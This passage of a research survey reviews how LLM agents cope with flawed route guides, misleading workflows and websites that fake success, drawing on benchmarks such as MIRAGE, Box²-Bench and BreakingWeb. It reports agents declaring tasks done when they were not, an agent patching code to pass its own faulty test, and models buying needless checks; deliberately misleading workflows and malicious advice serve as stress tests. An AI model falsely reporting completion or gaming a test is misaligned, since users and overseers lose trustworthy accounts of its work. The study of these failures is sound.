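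In the village and dungeon, comparing each model under each flawed condition with its no-guide score gives 75 comparisons. The agent does worse with the guide in 13 of them, and five of those differences survive. Four of the five involve a closed road, and the other involves pedestrians and lamps. All five come from GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B. GPT-4.1-mini, given the same guides for the same closed roads, beats its no-guide score by more than 40 points.

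Even these five cases are uncertain, because Fu and colleagues ran agents without a guide only in unchanged villages and dungeons. Barriers can force a longer route, so an agent with no guide might also do worse at a closed road, and the fair baseline for GPT-4o-mini could be below 32%. The loss has the same problem. The published comparison is

S(old guide, old map) − S(old guide, new map)

and it includes any extra difficulty of the new map. To isolate the guide's contribution, a researcher would have to run agents on the new map with the old guide, with a corrected guide and with none.

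Software work provides better evidence that partial guidance can be worse than none. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, gave four models 497 real bug reports to fix. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. Liu and colleagues then removed only the reproduction step or only the validation step, and concluded that an incomplete plan does more damage than no plan.

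DeepSeek-V3 scored only slightly lower without the validation step. DeepSeek-R1 scored much lower without the reproduction step, but it produced malformed tool calls in 349 cases, so its score is weak evidence about how models use plans.

The other two models, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only that step. Both have the habit from training, and the incomplete plan seems to have suppressed it, perhaps because an agent given three steps treats the list as complete. The same thing may have happened with the half-deleted web guides, although Fu and colleagues don't test for it.

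A guide with a positive net value can still hurt on some tasks. Without a plan, each of the four models fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the complete plan. Much of this was luck, but 4 to 16 such bugs per model remained after repeated runs. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent had followed the plan and written a faulty test, then kept patching the code to pass it. They warn that the models may have seen some of the correct fixes in training, which would inflate the no-plan scores and make the plan's net value look smaller than it is.

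Nobody appears to have published a rerun of MIRAGE on models newer than the original ones from 2024 and 2025. The closest recent studies tested much worse guidance. Wang and colleagues paired 2026 models with tasks and found that misleading workflows had a negative net value in all 12 pairings. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that advice from a malicious adviser lowered Claude Opus 4.8's performance by 75% in web navigation but only 10% in code merging. Well-meant advice generally raised agents above their no-advice scores. Most MIRAGE guides are right apart from the flaw that the designers put in, so an agent can still benefit from the rest, whereas the misleading workflows and malicious advice in the newer studies were written to mislead.

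## Noticing a flaw and recovering from it

An agent can benefit from the sound parts of a guide and still fail at the flawed part. To get around the closed road in the village, it has to notice that the barriers contradict the instruction to turn left, correctly identify the cause of the contradiction, and recover by finding another way to the house.

An agent that notices every mismatch can still fail by choosing the wrong response. A barrier leaves little doubt about the cause, and if a pedestrian is in the way, the agent should just wait. Other mismatches are harder to diagnose. Suppose the agent turns left as instructed and finds trees instead of a road. It may have miscounted the intersections, in which case it should go back and follow the guide more carefully. But if the guide gave the wrong number, following it again will lead to the same trees.

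If a mismatch has only two possible causes, a flawed guide or the agent's own slip, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

P(flaw | mismatch) / P(slip | mismatch) = [P(mismatch | flaw) / P(mismatch | slip)] × [P(flaw) / P(slip)]

The left bracket measures how well the observation separates the two causes. It is large for barriers, because miscounting doesn't make an agent especially likely to run into one. It may be close to 1 for trees, in which case the agent has to rely on the right bracket, which is how often guides are wrong compared with how often the agent makes a mistake.

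### Snow-covered firs and corn in the store

Fu and colleagues print excerpts from two failed attempts. In the village, the agent follows a scenery guide written in summer, with an instruction to turn left after seeing green firs behind to the left and a dense cluster of red bushes. The agent reaches the right spot in winter and finds the firs and bushes covered in snow. It writes that it sees both but that, because they are snow-covered, it should go on "until I see the target pattern", and it drives past the turning.

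Fu and colleagues label this a failure to realise that the guide is misaligned. The agent's written thought suggests that it noticed the difference but took it as a sign that it hadn't reached the turning yet. That would be sensible with an up-to-date scenery guide, so the mistake was to attribute the difference to its position rather than to the guide. It is unclear how often agents make this mistake. Winter changed no model's score by more than 8 points in the main experiments, but in a separate test of warnings, described below, an unwarned agent scored 46% with a correct scenery guide and 33% in winter.

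In the kitchen, the chef follows the guide's instructions to harvest crops at the farm, but the corn there needs a few more days to ripen. The chef goes to the store, which has raw corn in stock, but decides not to buy it because, according to the guide, corn comes from the farm. It returns to the restaurant to prepare the other ingredients and plans to wait for the corn.

This agent noticed the problem and found the solution, but it treated the farm as part of the order, when it was only the guide author's suggestion for getting corn. The program that evaluates the finished dish checks the ingredients, their preparation and the seasoning, but not where the corn came from. The agent seems to have confused the guidance with the goal, which is an easy mistake for a model that receives both as text.

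### How GPT-4.1-mini fails

Fu and colleagues also sorted the failures of their ReAct agent running on GPT-4.1-mini into four categories: the agent didn't notice the flaw, noticed it but couldn't fix the problem, was "misguided", or made a general mistake. They did this separately for altered guides and altered environments in the village, the kitchen and the dungeon.

In the village with altered guides, the agent didn't notice the flaw in 77% of its failures. Unnoticed flaws accounted for no more than 66% of failures in any of the other five groups. Fu and colleagues report that the agent was misguided more often in the dungeon. In the village, too, it was misguided more often when the environment had changed than when the guide had.

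The village result makes sense given what the agent observes after each kind of flaw. An agent that drives three tiles instead of four sees ordinary road and gets no error message, but one that drives into a barrier doesn't move.

The categories are less clear than they look. Fu and colleagues' chart labels one category "Misguided", but their text describes it as not following correct guidance. An agent that crafts a weapon from a false recipe is misguided in the usual sense, yet it followed its guide exactly. There is also no category for wrong attribution, so the agent in the snow would presumably count as not noticing. The kitchen shares are also based on very few cases. GPT-4.1-mini failed only 4%, 6% and 12% of the tasks in the three kitchen conditions with altered guides. That is at most about 22 failures, so one failure changes a share by about 5 points or more.

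### Warning the agent

If agents don't suspect their guides, the obvious remedy is to warn them that the guide may be wrong. Fu and colleagues gave an agent a hint about the type of flaw to expect, such as misleading directions, and a demonstration of a plausible recovery. They repeated the experiment with five different demonstrations so that the result wouldn't depend on one that happened to work well. The table gives success rates in percent.

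| Setting | Guide and environment | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | Correct tile counts | 90 | 90 |
| | Wrong tile counts | 22 | 16 |
| | Tile counts, closed road | 8 | 6 |
| | Correct scenery | 46 | 43 |
| | Scenery, winter | 33 | 30 |
| Kitchen | Perfect recipe | 65 | 58 |
| | Perfect recipe, ingredients lost from storage | 48 | 60 |

The warning helped only when ingredients had run out or spoiled in the restaurant. The chef can easily see this problem, if not immediately then when trying to use the ingredient, and can fix it by fetching another one. A demonstration can teach this response, which works in nearly every such task.

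When tile counts are wrong, a warned agent still doesn't know which ones are wrong or whether they are too high or too low. If a guide contains four counts and each may be correct, too high by one or too low by one, the true route could be any of 3^4 = 81 versions. The agent has to work out the right one from the landmarks, and the warning doesn't make it any better at that. At the closed road, the agent hardly needs a warning to notice the barriers, but it still has to find a detour while seeing only nine tiles at a time.

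The warning also seems to have done some harm. With a perfect recipe, it lowered success from 65% to 58%, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the agent second-guessing accurate instructions. By Bayes' rule, a warning raises the agent's estimate of P(flaw) whether or not the guide has a flaw, but adds no evidence to help it tell a flaw from a slip. The agent therefore blames the guide more often, including when the guide is right.

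A designer who doesn't know in advance which guides are flawed has to weigh one effect against the other. If a share p of kitchen tasks involves lost ingredients and the rest go to plan, the warning changes the success rate by

12p − 7(1 − p)

percentage points. This is positive only when p is above 7/19, or about 37%. If storage losses are rarer than that, the agent does better without the warning.

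These figures are rough. Fu and colleagues don't name the model, though it was evidently not GPT-4.1-mini, which scores 68% with wrong tile counts and no warning. They also don't give the number of tasks behind each score. If it was 100, the 12-point gain is only 1.7 times its standard error, and the losses are even less certain. The agent also received the hint and the demonstration together, so either could have caused the gain. Outside a test, nobody could tell the agent which type of flaw to expect, so the warning would have to be general and would probably help less.

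### Letting the agent try again

Reflexion lets an agent write notes on a failed attempt and start over, which should help it identify what caused the failure. An agent that has followed the guide carefully and still failed has better reason to doubt the guide than one that has tried only once. Fu and colleagues ran Reflexion on GPT-4.1-mini with up to three attempts, and after each failure they showed the agent a short, general list of things that could have gone wrong.

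The gains were small. In the published summary, success with misaligned village guides rose from 65% to 67%, or from 75% to 77% with the averages corrected. Success with false crafting recipes stayed at 12%. Since retries can only help with tasks that the agent failed the first time, it is useful to look at the share of those failures that they turned into successes:

rescued share = (S_retries − S_single) / (100% − S_single)

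| Flaw | One attempt | Up to three | Rescued share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village, misaligned guides | 75% | 77% | 9% |
| Village, wrong counts | 72% | 75% | 11% |
| Kitchen, similar dish's recipe | 88% | 94% | 50% |
| Dungeon, false recipe | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Dungeon, renamed items | 34% | 34% | 0% |
| Dungeon, moved items | 50% | 54% | 8% |

The 50% success rate in the kitchen is probably three tasks out of six. Fu and colleagues conclude that reflection makes the agent slightly more robust. But when a single success is enough, extra attempts can hardly lower the score, and it didn't fall in any of the 28 conditions they tested. The extra attempts might raise it by a few points even if the reflections contained little insight.

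The false recipe is the most telling case. Crafting from it doesn't produce a usable weapon, which is evidence against it, and a single command lists the true recipes. Three attempts should be enough for an agent that suspects its guide, so its failure to recover suggests that it kept looking for the fault in its own play. The agent's reflections would settle this, but Fu and colleagues don't quote any. The agent also starts each new attempt with the same false recipe in its context. Retrying gives it more evidence that the recipe is wrong, but it still has to draw that conclusion.

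### Websites that report false success

Tests on websites with deliberate faults suggest that models newer than GPT-4.1-mini, which dates from 2025, still often fail to notice problems, though they may notice more than it does. These tests give the agent no guide, so the misleading information comes from the website.

*PrimBench* is a benchmark with replicas of seven sites, including Gmail, Amazon and a patient portal. It runs a task once on the normal site and once with a controlled change, such as an error message, a decoy item or a "Saved" notice for a change that the server never stored. An attentive user must be able to detect each change and work around it with a few extra actions. In one example, the task is to star an email, but the server answers the first two requests with a temporary error, so the agent has to retry. An agent that replies "Done" without retrying fails, because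 the scoring program checks the server's records and ignores what the page displays.

In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on BreakingWeb, which has 519 pairs of tasks and is apparently a later version of the same benchmark. The agents read the page as text and ran on models including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes to the sites lowered the agents' success rates by 18 to 28 percentage points. On average, each agent failed about half of the tasks it had solved on the normal site. People's success rates fell by 10 points on their first attempt at a task and by 6 when they repeated it.

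When these six agents failed, they usually did not notice. In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues could classify, the agent declared the task finished although a required change was missing. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an Amazon order, received a forged success response, and stopped at the fifth step without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on the unmodified site. Of the 504 runs affected by forged success responses, 70% failed.

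Agents that saw only screenshots had a different problem. Two of the three mostly failed by repeating the same action at least five times in a row, and they were still repeating it when the run ended.

*PrimBench* sorts its changes by the ability each is meant to test. Verification, or checking that an action took effect, is close to noticing. Backtracking and exploration are forms of recovery. Another ability, patience, is the right response only if the agent has correctly judged that a fault is temporary. According to the documentation, a drop in performance isolates the failing ability, but the results don't support this. The Amazon return counts as a backtracking task, yet Gemini never reached the point of needing to backtrack because it didn't notice that anything had gone wrong. Yin and colleagues are more cautious and use the labels only to organise their results.

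They propose that text-based agents re-read the relevant page before declaring a task finished. They expect this to help more than a longer step limit, since these agents usually stop before reaching the limit. They haven't tested the proposal. Fu and colleagues' warning makes the agent more suspicious without giving it new evidence, whereas re-reading the order's status shows whether the return went through.

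### When agents choose to check

Checking usually uses resources, so the agent has to decide when it is worthwhile. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) studies this decision in a game on a grid of up to 10 by 10 tiles, where the agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. The agent sees a 5 by 5 window, and some of the tiles in it may be shown incorrectly. It can use energy to widen its view for one step or to reveal hidden tiles nearby. Conditions change every 25 steps, the agent may be moved to a different place every 50 steps, and its movements become less reliable after 100 steps.

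There is no guide here either, but an agent that relies on what it saw 40 steps ago is in much the same position as one with an old route description.

Four of the five models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) requested information mainly in their first few steps, then almost stopped checking and mostly moved. They did most of their checking before anything had changed, although the prompt included a warning that the world could change and that observations could be wrong. Like Fu and colleagues' hint, this general warning didn't indicate when the agent should be suspicious.

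Checking less over time isn't necessarily a mistake. Checking uses energy, and an agent sees new tiles as it moves without using extra energy. The game also logs some changes and failed moves, so the agent can sometimes learn about them from the log instead. GPT-5 mini checked the most early on and needed the fewest steps in the games it won, but it didn't win the most games. On the smallest grid it won 34%, against 48% to 50% for the other three. Each score comes from 50 games, which gives a standard error of about 7 points, so even that gap is not firm evidence that early checking reduces wins.

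Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one difficulty at a time and found odd patterns, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro doing better with moderate noise than with none. These patterns may well be chance, because each score comes from five games and a single win or loss moves it by 20 points.

### Detecting errors in route instructions

Another approach is to give the job of noticing to a separate program. Researchers who build robots that follow route instructions have worked on this since before MIRAGE. Taioli and colleagues, who swapped words in correct instructions, define error detection as a function

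d_π: I × O → {True, False}

where I is the instruction and O is the set of observations that a robot with policy π collected while following it. If the result is True, another function, l_π, gives the positions of the wrong words.

The subscript π means that the detector is specific to one navigator. A robot that navigates poorly often strays from a correct route and then sees things the instruction doesn't mention. To be accurate, its detector has to learn which mismatches the robot tends to cause itself. The definition therefore covers deciding whether the robot or the instruction caused a mismatch, as well as noticing the mismatch.

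These early detectors ran only after the robot had finished, too late to save the attempt. *I2EDL* (2024) runs the detector during the journey. When the detector flags a possible error, the robot asks the user about the words in the instruction that look wrong. Finding those words matters because a robot that kept asking vague questions would soon take more effort to use than it saved.

*IMAC-AgriVLN* (2026) instead lets a farm robot correct its instructions without asking. In one test, the researchers replaced "signboard" with "billboard". The correcting module reasoned that a billboard would be much larger than anything in view, and changed the word to "sign". In another, they replaced "rotate" with "move", and the module introduced further errors when it tried to correct the instruction. The robot had managed both tasks with the original instructions. The researchers blame the second failure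 on overly aggressive error-spotting, the same problem that warned agents had with a perfect recipe. The type of word may also matter, because a camera image can show that there is no billboard but can't easily show whether the person who wrote the instruction meant the robot to turn or to drive.

*AVERT-VLN* (2026) runs a monitor alongside the navigator to compare the instruction with what the robot has seen so far. When the two don't match, a person supplies a correction. The monitor's training began with 40,000 normal journeys and then added journeys that went wrong. Together, the monitor and human help raised success rates for all three types of navigator tested.

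A correction can get a robot moving again without fixing the underlying mistake. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Routes to Steps*, point out that telling a robot its next move doesn't reveal whether it chose the wrong part of the instruction or carried out the right part badly. If it wrongly estimates that it has passed the kitchen, it may follow the correction and then continue from the wrong part of the instruction. Their system therefore estimates how far along the instruction the robot is before choosing a movement.

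Even a recent model given ordinary instructions has trouble turning back after a wrong turn. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) examines a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 failed 18 of 100 tasks from R2R-CE, a standard set of route instructions for simulated buildings. In 11 of the 18, the agent took the most obvious match to the instructions at a branch and never undid the choice. On one route that mentioned "the leftmost door", it went through an open door in the centre, although its scan had shown an open doorway on another wall. It then passed a painting on the wrong side of the corridor and kept going. Opus 5.5 helped produce these diagnoses from the logs, and no person checked them independently. The failures were fairly stable, since the agent failed nine of the 18 tasks in all three repetitions of the run.

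## Relying on guidance selectively

Warning an agent about its guide can make it benefit less from a good one, as happened to the chef with the perfect recipe. The better aim is to rely on guidance selectively, using it where it helps and overriding it where it misleads. Wang and colleagues call this "thinking outside the box", a term they also use for moving beyond a guide when the agent finds a better strategy.

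Researchers who study how people use AI advice have a similar idea, called appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) separately measures the share of helpful advice that people accept and the share of unhelpful advice that they reject. Someone who rejects all advice gets 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

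The same problem arises with agents. Suppose three hypothetical agents have these success rates:

| Agent | No guide | Good guide | Bad guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every guide | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Ignores every guide | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Relies selectively | 60% | 80% | 60% |

An agent that ignores every guide is perfectly robust to bad ones, but it gains nothing from good ones. On a test with only bad guides, it would score the same as a selective agent that follows only good guides.

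### Skill, obedience and distrust

All three agents are equally skilled, since each solves 60% of the tasks alone. A much weaker agent that scored 20%, 40% and 20% would be just as selective as the third. In practice, skill and selectivity probably overlap, because spotting a wrong step often takes the same knowledge as working out the right one.

Selective reliance only makes sense for guidance that an agent is free to override, not for binding instructions. *PolicyGuide* (2026) studies customer-service agents that must follow company policies when they book flights and change orders. Compliance depends on the procedure as well as the final action, so an agent that skips a required check has failed even if the customer gets the right flight.

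General distrust is a different failing. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) measured something close to it by giving seven models 324 scenarios involving an imperfect partner. In each scenario, the model makes three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, pay to check the partner's work or take over. The prompt states the rules and costs, so Chu and Huang can calculate the best choice at every point. A check is worth paying for only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

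In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. In 32 scenarios where the best first move was not to test, Claude Sonnet 5 tested in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been useless even if they had been free, because no result could have led to a better decision later.

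These two models did respond to evidence. In a scenario about contracts, the best policy is to keep the ordinary contract after the partner succeeds and switch to a performance-based one after the partner fails. Both models chose the performance-based contract after a success and a guaranteed one after a failure. They were right to become more cautious after a failure, but they were too cautious in both cases.

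GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so a model can make nearly all of these choices correctly when the prompt states the odds. Guides rarely come with odds, so the agent usually has to judge the guide's reliability from its recommendations and from what happens during the task.

### Box²-Bench

Wang and colleagues published Box²-Bench in September 2026 to test this judgement. The benchmark varies the workflow while keeping the model and task the same. The table describes the five conditions for the three strongest models tested and gives results for one of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 30 mathematics problems.

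| Condition | What the model receives | Score | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No workflow | S_0 | 76.7% (23 solved) |
| Good | Eight useful steps | S_G | 83.3% (25) |
| Partial | The first four useful steps | S_P | 80.0% (24) |
| Mixed | The first four useful steps, then four misleading ones | S_M | 43.3% (13) |
| Bad | An eight-step misleading workflow | S_B | 33.3% (10) |

Four differences summarise the results:

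Δ_use = S_G − S_0

Δ_bad = S_B − S_0

Δ_stop = S_P − S_G

Δ_switch = S_M − S_P

Δ_use and Δ_bad are the net values of a good and a bad workflow. Δ_stop is the effect of cutting a good workflow short, and Δ_switch is the effect of continuing with bad steps instead of stopping. Gemini 3.7 Flash solves two more problems with a good workflow (Δ_use = +6.7 points) and 13 fewer with a bad one (Δ_bad = −43.3 points). It solves one fewer problem when a good workflow stops halfway (Δ_stop = −3.3 points), and 11 fewer than that when it continues with misleading steps (Δ_switch = −36.7 points).

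A selective agent would have a positive Δ_use wherever the workflow could help, and a Δ_bad and Δ_switch near zero. The table gives the effects in percentage points for all 12 model-task pairs.

| Task | Model | S_0 | Δ_use | Δ_bad | Δ_stop | Δ_switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7% | +6.7 | −43.3 | −3.3 | −36.7 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.7% | +3.3 | −10.0 | +3.3 | −10.0 |
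| | GLM 5.2 | 80.0% | 0.0 | −40.0 | +3.3 | −26.7 |
| Software | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.0% | −6.7 | −10.0 | +6.7 | −3.3 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.7% | +10.0 | −13.3 | 0.0 | −10.0 |
| | GLM 5.2 | 23.3% | 0.0 | −3.3 | −6.7 | +6.7 |
| Web research | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 46.7% | 0.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.0% | +3.3 | −10.0 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| | GLM 5.2 | 13.3% | +3.3 | −3.3 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
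| Tool use | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.4% | +5.9 | −8.8 | +4.5 | −7.3 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.3% | +13.7 | −12.0 | +0.6 | −13.2 |
| | GLM 5.2 | 45.6% | +16.8 | −2.3 | +0.5 | −8.7 |

Good workflows raised scores in eight of the 12 pairings, and bad ones lowered them in all 12, by 2.3 to 43.3 points. Mixed workflows did worse than partial ones in 10 pairings.

Each kind of task has only 30 examples, so one answer is worth 3.3 points. Three of the eight gains from good workflows and two of the losses from bad ones amount to a single task each. A 10-point loss, which is three tasks, could easily be chance, but the losses of 12 and 13 mathematics problems could not. The consistent direction of the losses is stronger evidence than most of the individual losses, though the three models worked on the same tasks with the same workflows, so the same few bad workflows could have caused losses in all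 three.

Δ_stop averages almost exactly zero, so losing the second half of a good workflow lowered these models' performance very little. Fu and colleagues' web agent, by contrast, lost up to 50 points when its guide skipped one step. The two results involve different models, but also different kinds of gap. When a workflow ends early, the agent can plan the rest itself, but when a guide skips a step in the middle, the agent's next instruction may not yet be possible to carry out.

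The language model Qwen3.5-Plus wrote these workflows, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed them. In a bad workflow, the first four steps are mostly harmless preparation, the fifth introduces an error, and the last three build on it, sometimes with a check that appears to confirm the wrong result. The reviewer's criteria rule out errors that are obvious or that cancel out, so these workflows are much more misleading than a route guide with a miscounted turning. Wang and colleagues say the workflows don't show how often people make such mistakes, and they want future tests to use guidance written by people.

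"Good" also means only that the reviewer approved the workflow. The workflow may be no better than the plan the tested model would have made itself, so a Δ_use of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to take good advice.

### Does trust persist after the guidance turns bad?

Partial and mixed workflows share their first four steps, so any systematic difference between them must come from the misleading steps that follow. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to inertia, meaning that useful early steps lead the model to rely on the workflow, and it keeps relying on it when later steps are misleading.

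The drop shows that bad advice is worse than no advice, but that would be true even if the good start did not affect the model's trust. A better test would compare the same bad ending after a useful opening and after a neutral one. The benchmark comes close because the bad workflow has a mostly neutral opening and the same last four steps as the mixed one. If early trust made the ending more harmful, Δ_switch should be worse than Δ_bad. Δ_switch is worse in only two of the 12 pairings, and its average loss is smaller, at 9.9 points compared with 13.9 for Δ_bad.

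This doesn't rule out inertia. The useful opening may give the model correct intermediate results that protect it from the bad ending, and this could hide an effect of trust. In mathematics, the "neutral" opening can also steer the model towards an unsuitable method before the error appears.

Simple obedience would produce the same drop. One task is to count the permutations of six numbers whose order divides 6. A permutation's order is the number of times you must repeat it to return everything to its original place. The condition is correct in the first part of the mixed workflow, but the later part replaces "divides 6" with "equals 6", which changes the answer from 396 to 240. In the response that Wang and colleagues show, the untrained model recognised the inconsistency but still followed the later steps. It solved the problem in only one of 16 attempts. A model that notices the contradiction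 and still complies seems to be treating the workflow as an order, regardless of how reliable it thinks the workflow has been.

In other cases the model may keep trusting guidance because it has no evidence that the guidance has failed. People have this problem too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants adjusted their reliance on a model when they learned the right answers. In final trials without such feedback, the model's advice changed their minds 89% of the time when they had started with low confidence and 44% when they had started with high confidence. False feedback, such as when the last steps of a bad workflow wrongly confirm its result, is arguably worse than no feedback.

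It is also unclear whether the model receives the good and bad guidance at different times. In Wang and colleagues' training data for WebShop, the simulated shop, the input at every turn contains the whole workflow. If the evaluation works the same way, the model has read the bad steps before it acts on the good ones. Supplying one step at a time would be a fairer test of whether trust builds up and then persists.

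### Do larger models do better?

Wang and colleagues also tested models of different sizes from the same family. The table shows their results on 500 WebShop tasks. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The partial and mixed scores used to calculate Δ_switch in this table are averages over three versions, in which the guidance changes after two, four or six good steps.

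| Model | None | Good | Bad | Δ_bad | Δ_switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.8% | 35.8% | 15.2% | −5.6 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 35.6% | 15.4% | −9.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.6% | 40.8% | 17.2% | −11.4 | +0.5 |

A bad workflow hurts larger models more. The larger models do better on the shopping tasks unaided, but with a bad workflow all three models score within two points of each other. The larger models' higher unaided scores don't fully explain their bigger drop, because the 27B model also loses a larger share of its unaided successes (about 40%) than the 4B model does (about 27%).

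Each penalty is more than twice its standard error, but the increase from 5.6 to 11.4 points is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs are treated as independent. It is safer to conclude that size didn't make these models more robust.

Δ_switch shows the opposite pattern. The 27B model did as well with mixed workflows as with partial ones, and its mixed average of 39.5% is almost 11 points above its score with no workflow. If larger models simply followed guidance more readily, they should have done poorly here too. They may be better at keeping the benefit of a good start, such as a well-chosen search, when the later advice is poor.

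The mathematics results add little. On 30 competition problems, a bad workflow lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 20.0 points and Qwen3-8B's by 26.7, a difference of two problems. Qwen3-0.6B solved one more problem with the bad workflow, but it had solved only five without help.

### Should designers remove guidance as models improve?

If stronger models can plan for themselves and bad workflows still hurt them, one answer is to stop giving them workflows. Some evidence for this comes from software agents. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared a minimal harness with OpenCode, a full product with many more components. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on a similar test with a harness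 of roughly 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a much more elaborate one. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, found that strict written rules for school arithmetic helped GPT-4o and slightly hurt GPT-5, though he ran each prompt only once per problem.

The pattern reverses on harder work. Hu and colleagues found that when the task was to write a whole program from scratch, only the newest models consistently used the richer harness. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5.

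In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before running his experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, or harness. He tested five models on general-assistant questions that involve browsing and reading files. On the harder questions, accuracy varied between scaffolds by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 6 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 also gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did. Part of its 28-point gap may be due to the simplest scaffold having different tools. The gap also excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it.

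*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a reason why outside structure could help even a strong model. The model may be able to carry out every step of a procedure, such as trying an option and backtracking if it fails, without being able to represent the whole procedure.

Most of this evidence is indirect, because a harness also supplies tools, memory and repeated calls to the model, all of which an agent can keep without its workflow. Of the components Hu and colleagues tested separately, the closest to guidance was a set of written skills, such as how to diagnose a failed build. These skills helped both strong models they tried, but less than better tools did.

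Box²-Bench isolates the effect of the workflow. Good workflows raise scores by up to 16.8 points, for GLM 5.2 on tool use. The gains are smaller for the models that did better without a workflow (13.7 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 5.9 for Gemini 3.7 Flash), which fits the case for removing guidance. But even Gemini would do worse without its good workflows.

Whether removal pays depends on how often the workflows are bad. If a share q of them are bad and the rest are good, keeping them raises the average success rate as long as

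q < Δ_use / (Δ_use − Δ_bad)

The threshold is about 13% for Gemini 3.7 Flash in mathematics, 40% for the same model in tool use, and 88% for GLM 5.2 in tool use. These thresholds are rough, given 30 tasks each, and probably too strict for ordinary guidance, whose errors tend to be milder than the benchmark's. A designer can raise the threshold by writing better workflows, which increases Δ_use, or by making the agent more robust, which Wang and colleagues also tried to do through training. If Δ_bad reached zero while Δ_use stayed positive, the threshold would be 100%, and even a mostly unreliable collection of workflows would be worth keeping.

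## Ambiguous instructions: guess, explore or ask

An agent can override a bad guide only if it knows its goal, and sometimes the user's instruction leaves the goal unclear. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who tells a kitchen robot to make a coffee and pour it into a mug. The kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass one, so the user could mean either.

Suppose the robot also has a recipe that includes the step "add milk" but doesn't give the milk's location. The robot can find the milk by looking in the fridge and then the cupboards. But only the user can tell it which mug they want. Searching won't reveal that, just as driving around the village wouldn't reveal which Miller family the user meant.

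An instruction can also omit a value that the agent needs. For example, "Have the coffee ready when I get up" gives no time. Almost any time in the morning would fit, so the agent isn't choosing between two candidates. It may find the time in the user's calendar, but otherwise it has to ask or make one up.

Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the robot's surroundings. A request for a mug is unambiguous if the kitchen has only one. Ivanova and colleagues therefore call an instruction ambiguous if, given the state of the environment, some step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong one may have undesirable consequences. They also expect the robot to use common sense rather than ask, for example, whether it should wash the vegetables before making a salad.

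### The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

An agent should ask when the expected loss from acting on the likeliest reading exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. If that reading has probability p, a wrong guess costs L and a question costs c, the agent should ask when

(1 − p)L > c

This assumes that the user's answer resolves the ambiguity. Suppose the penalty for asking is 1 and the robot is 70% sure that the user wants the ceramic mug. The penalty for using the wrong mug is only 2, because the user can pour the coffee into the other one. The expected penalty for guessing is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the robot should pour the coffee into the ceramic mug without asking.

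Now suppose the user says "throw out the old soup", and the fridge has two containers of soup. The robot is 95% sure which one to throw out, but the loss from a mistake is 40, because somebody's dinner would be thrown away. The expected loss from guessing is 0.05 × 40 = 2, which is more than the loss from asking, so the robot should ask, even though it is much surer than it was about the mug. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" would get both cases wrong.

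Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise fixed thresholds for ignoring the stakes, and propose a more general calculation:

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ)U(θ, a)

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b)V(b_y) − V(b)

Here θ is something the user might want, b(θ) is the probability the agent assigns to it, and U(θ, a) is the value of action a if the user wants θ. V(b) is the value of the best action given the agent's current beliefs, and b_y is what the agent would believe after hearing answer y to question q. The agent asks the question with the highest VoI(q) − c if that value is positive. Otherwise, it acts.

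The calculation covers cases that the simple rule misses. The best action may be a hedge, such as moving both containers to the freezer. A question that couldn't change the agent's action has no value, like the useless tests in Chu and Huang's scenarios. The language model estimates the probabilities itself, partly by simulating how the user might reply.

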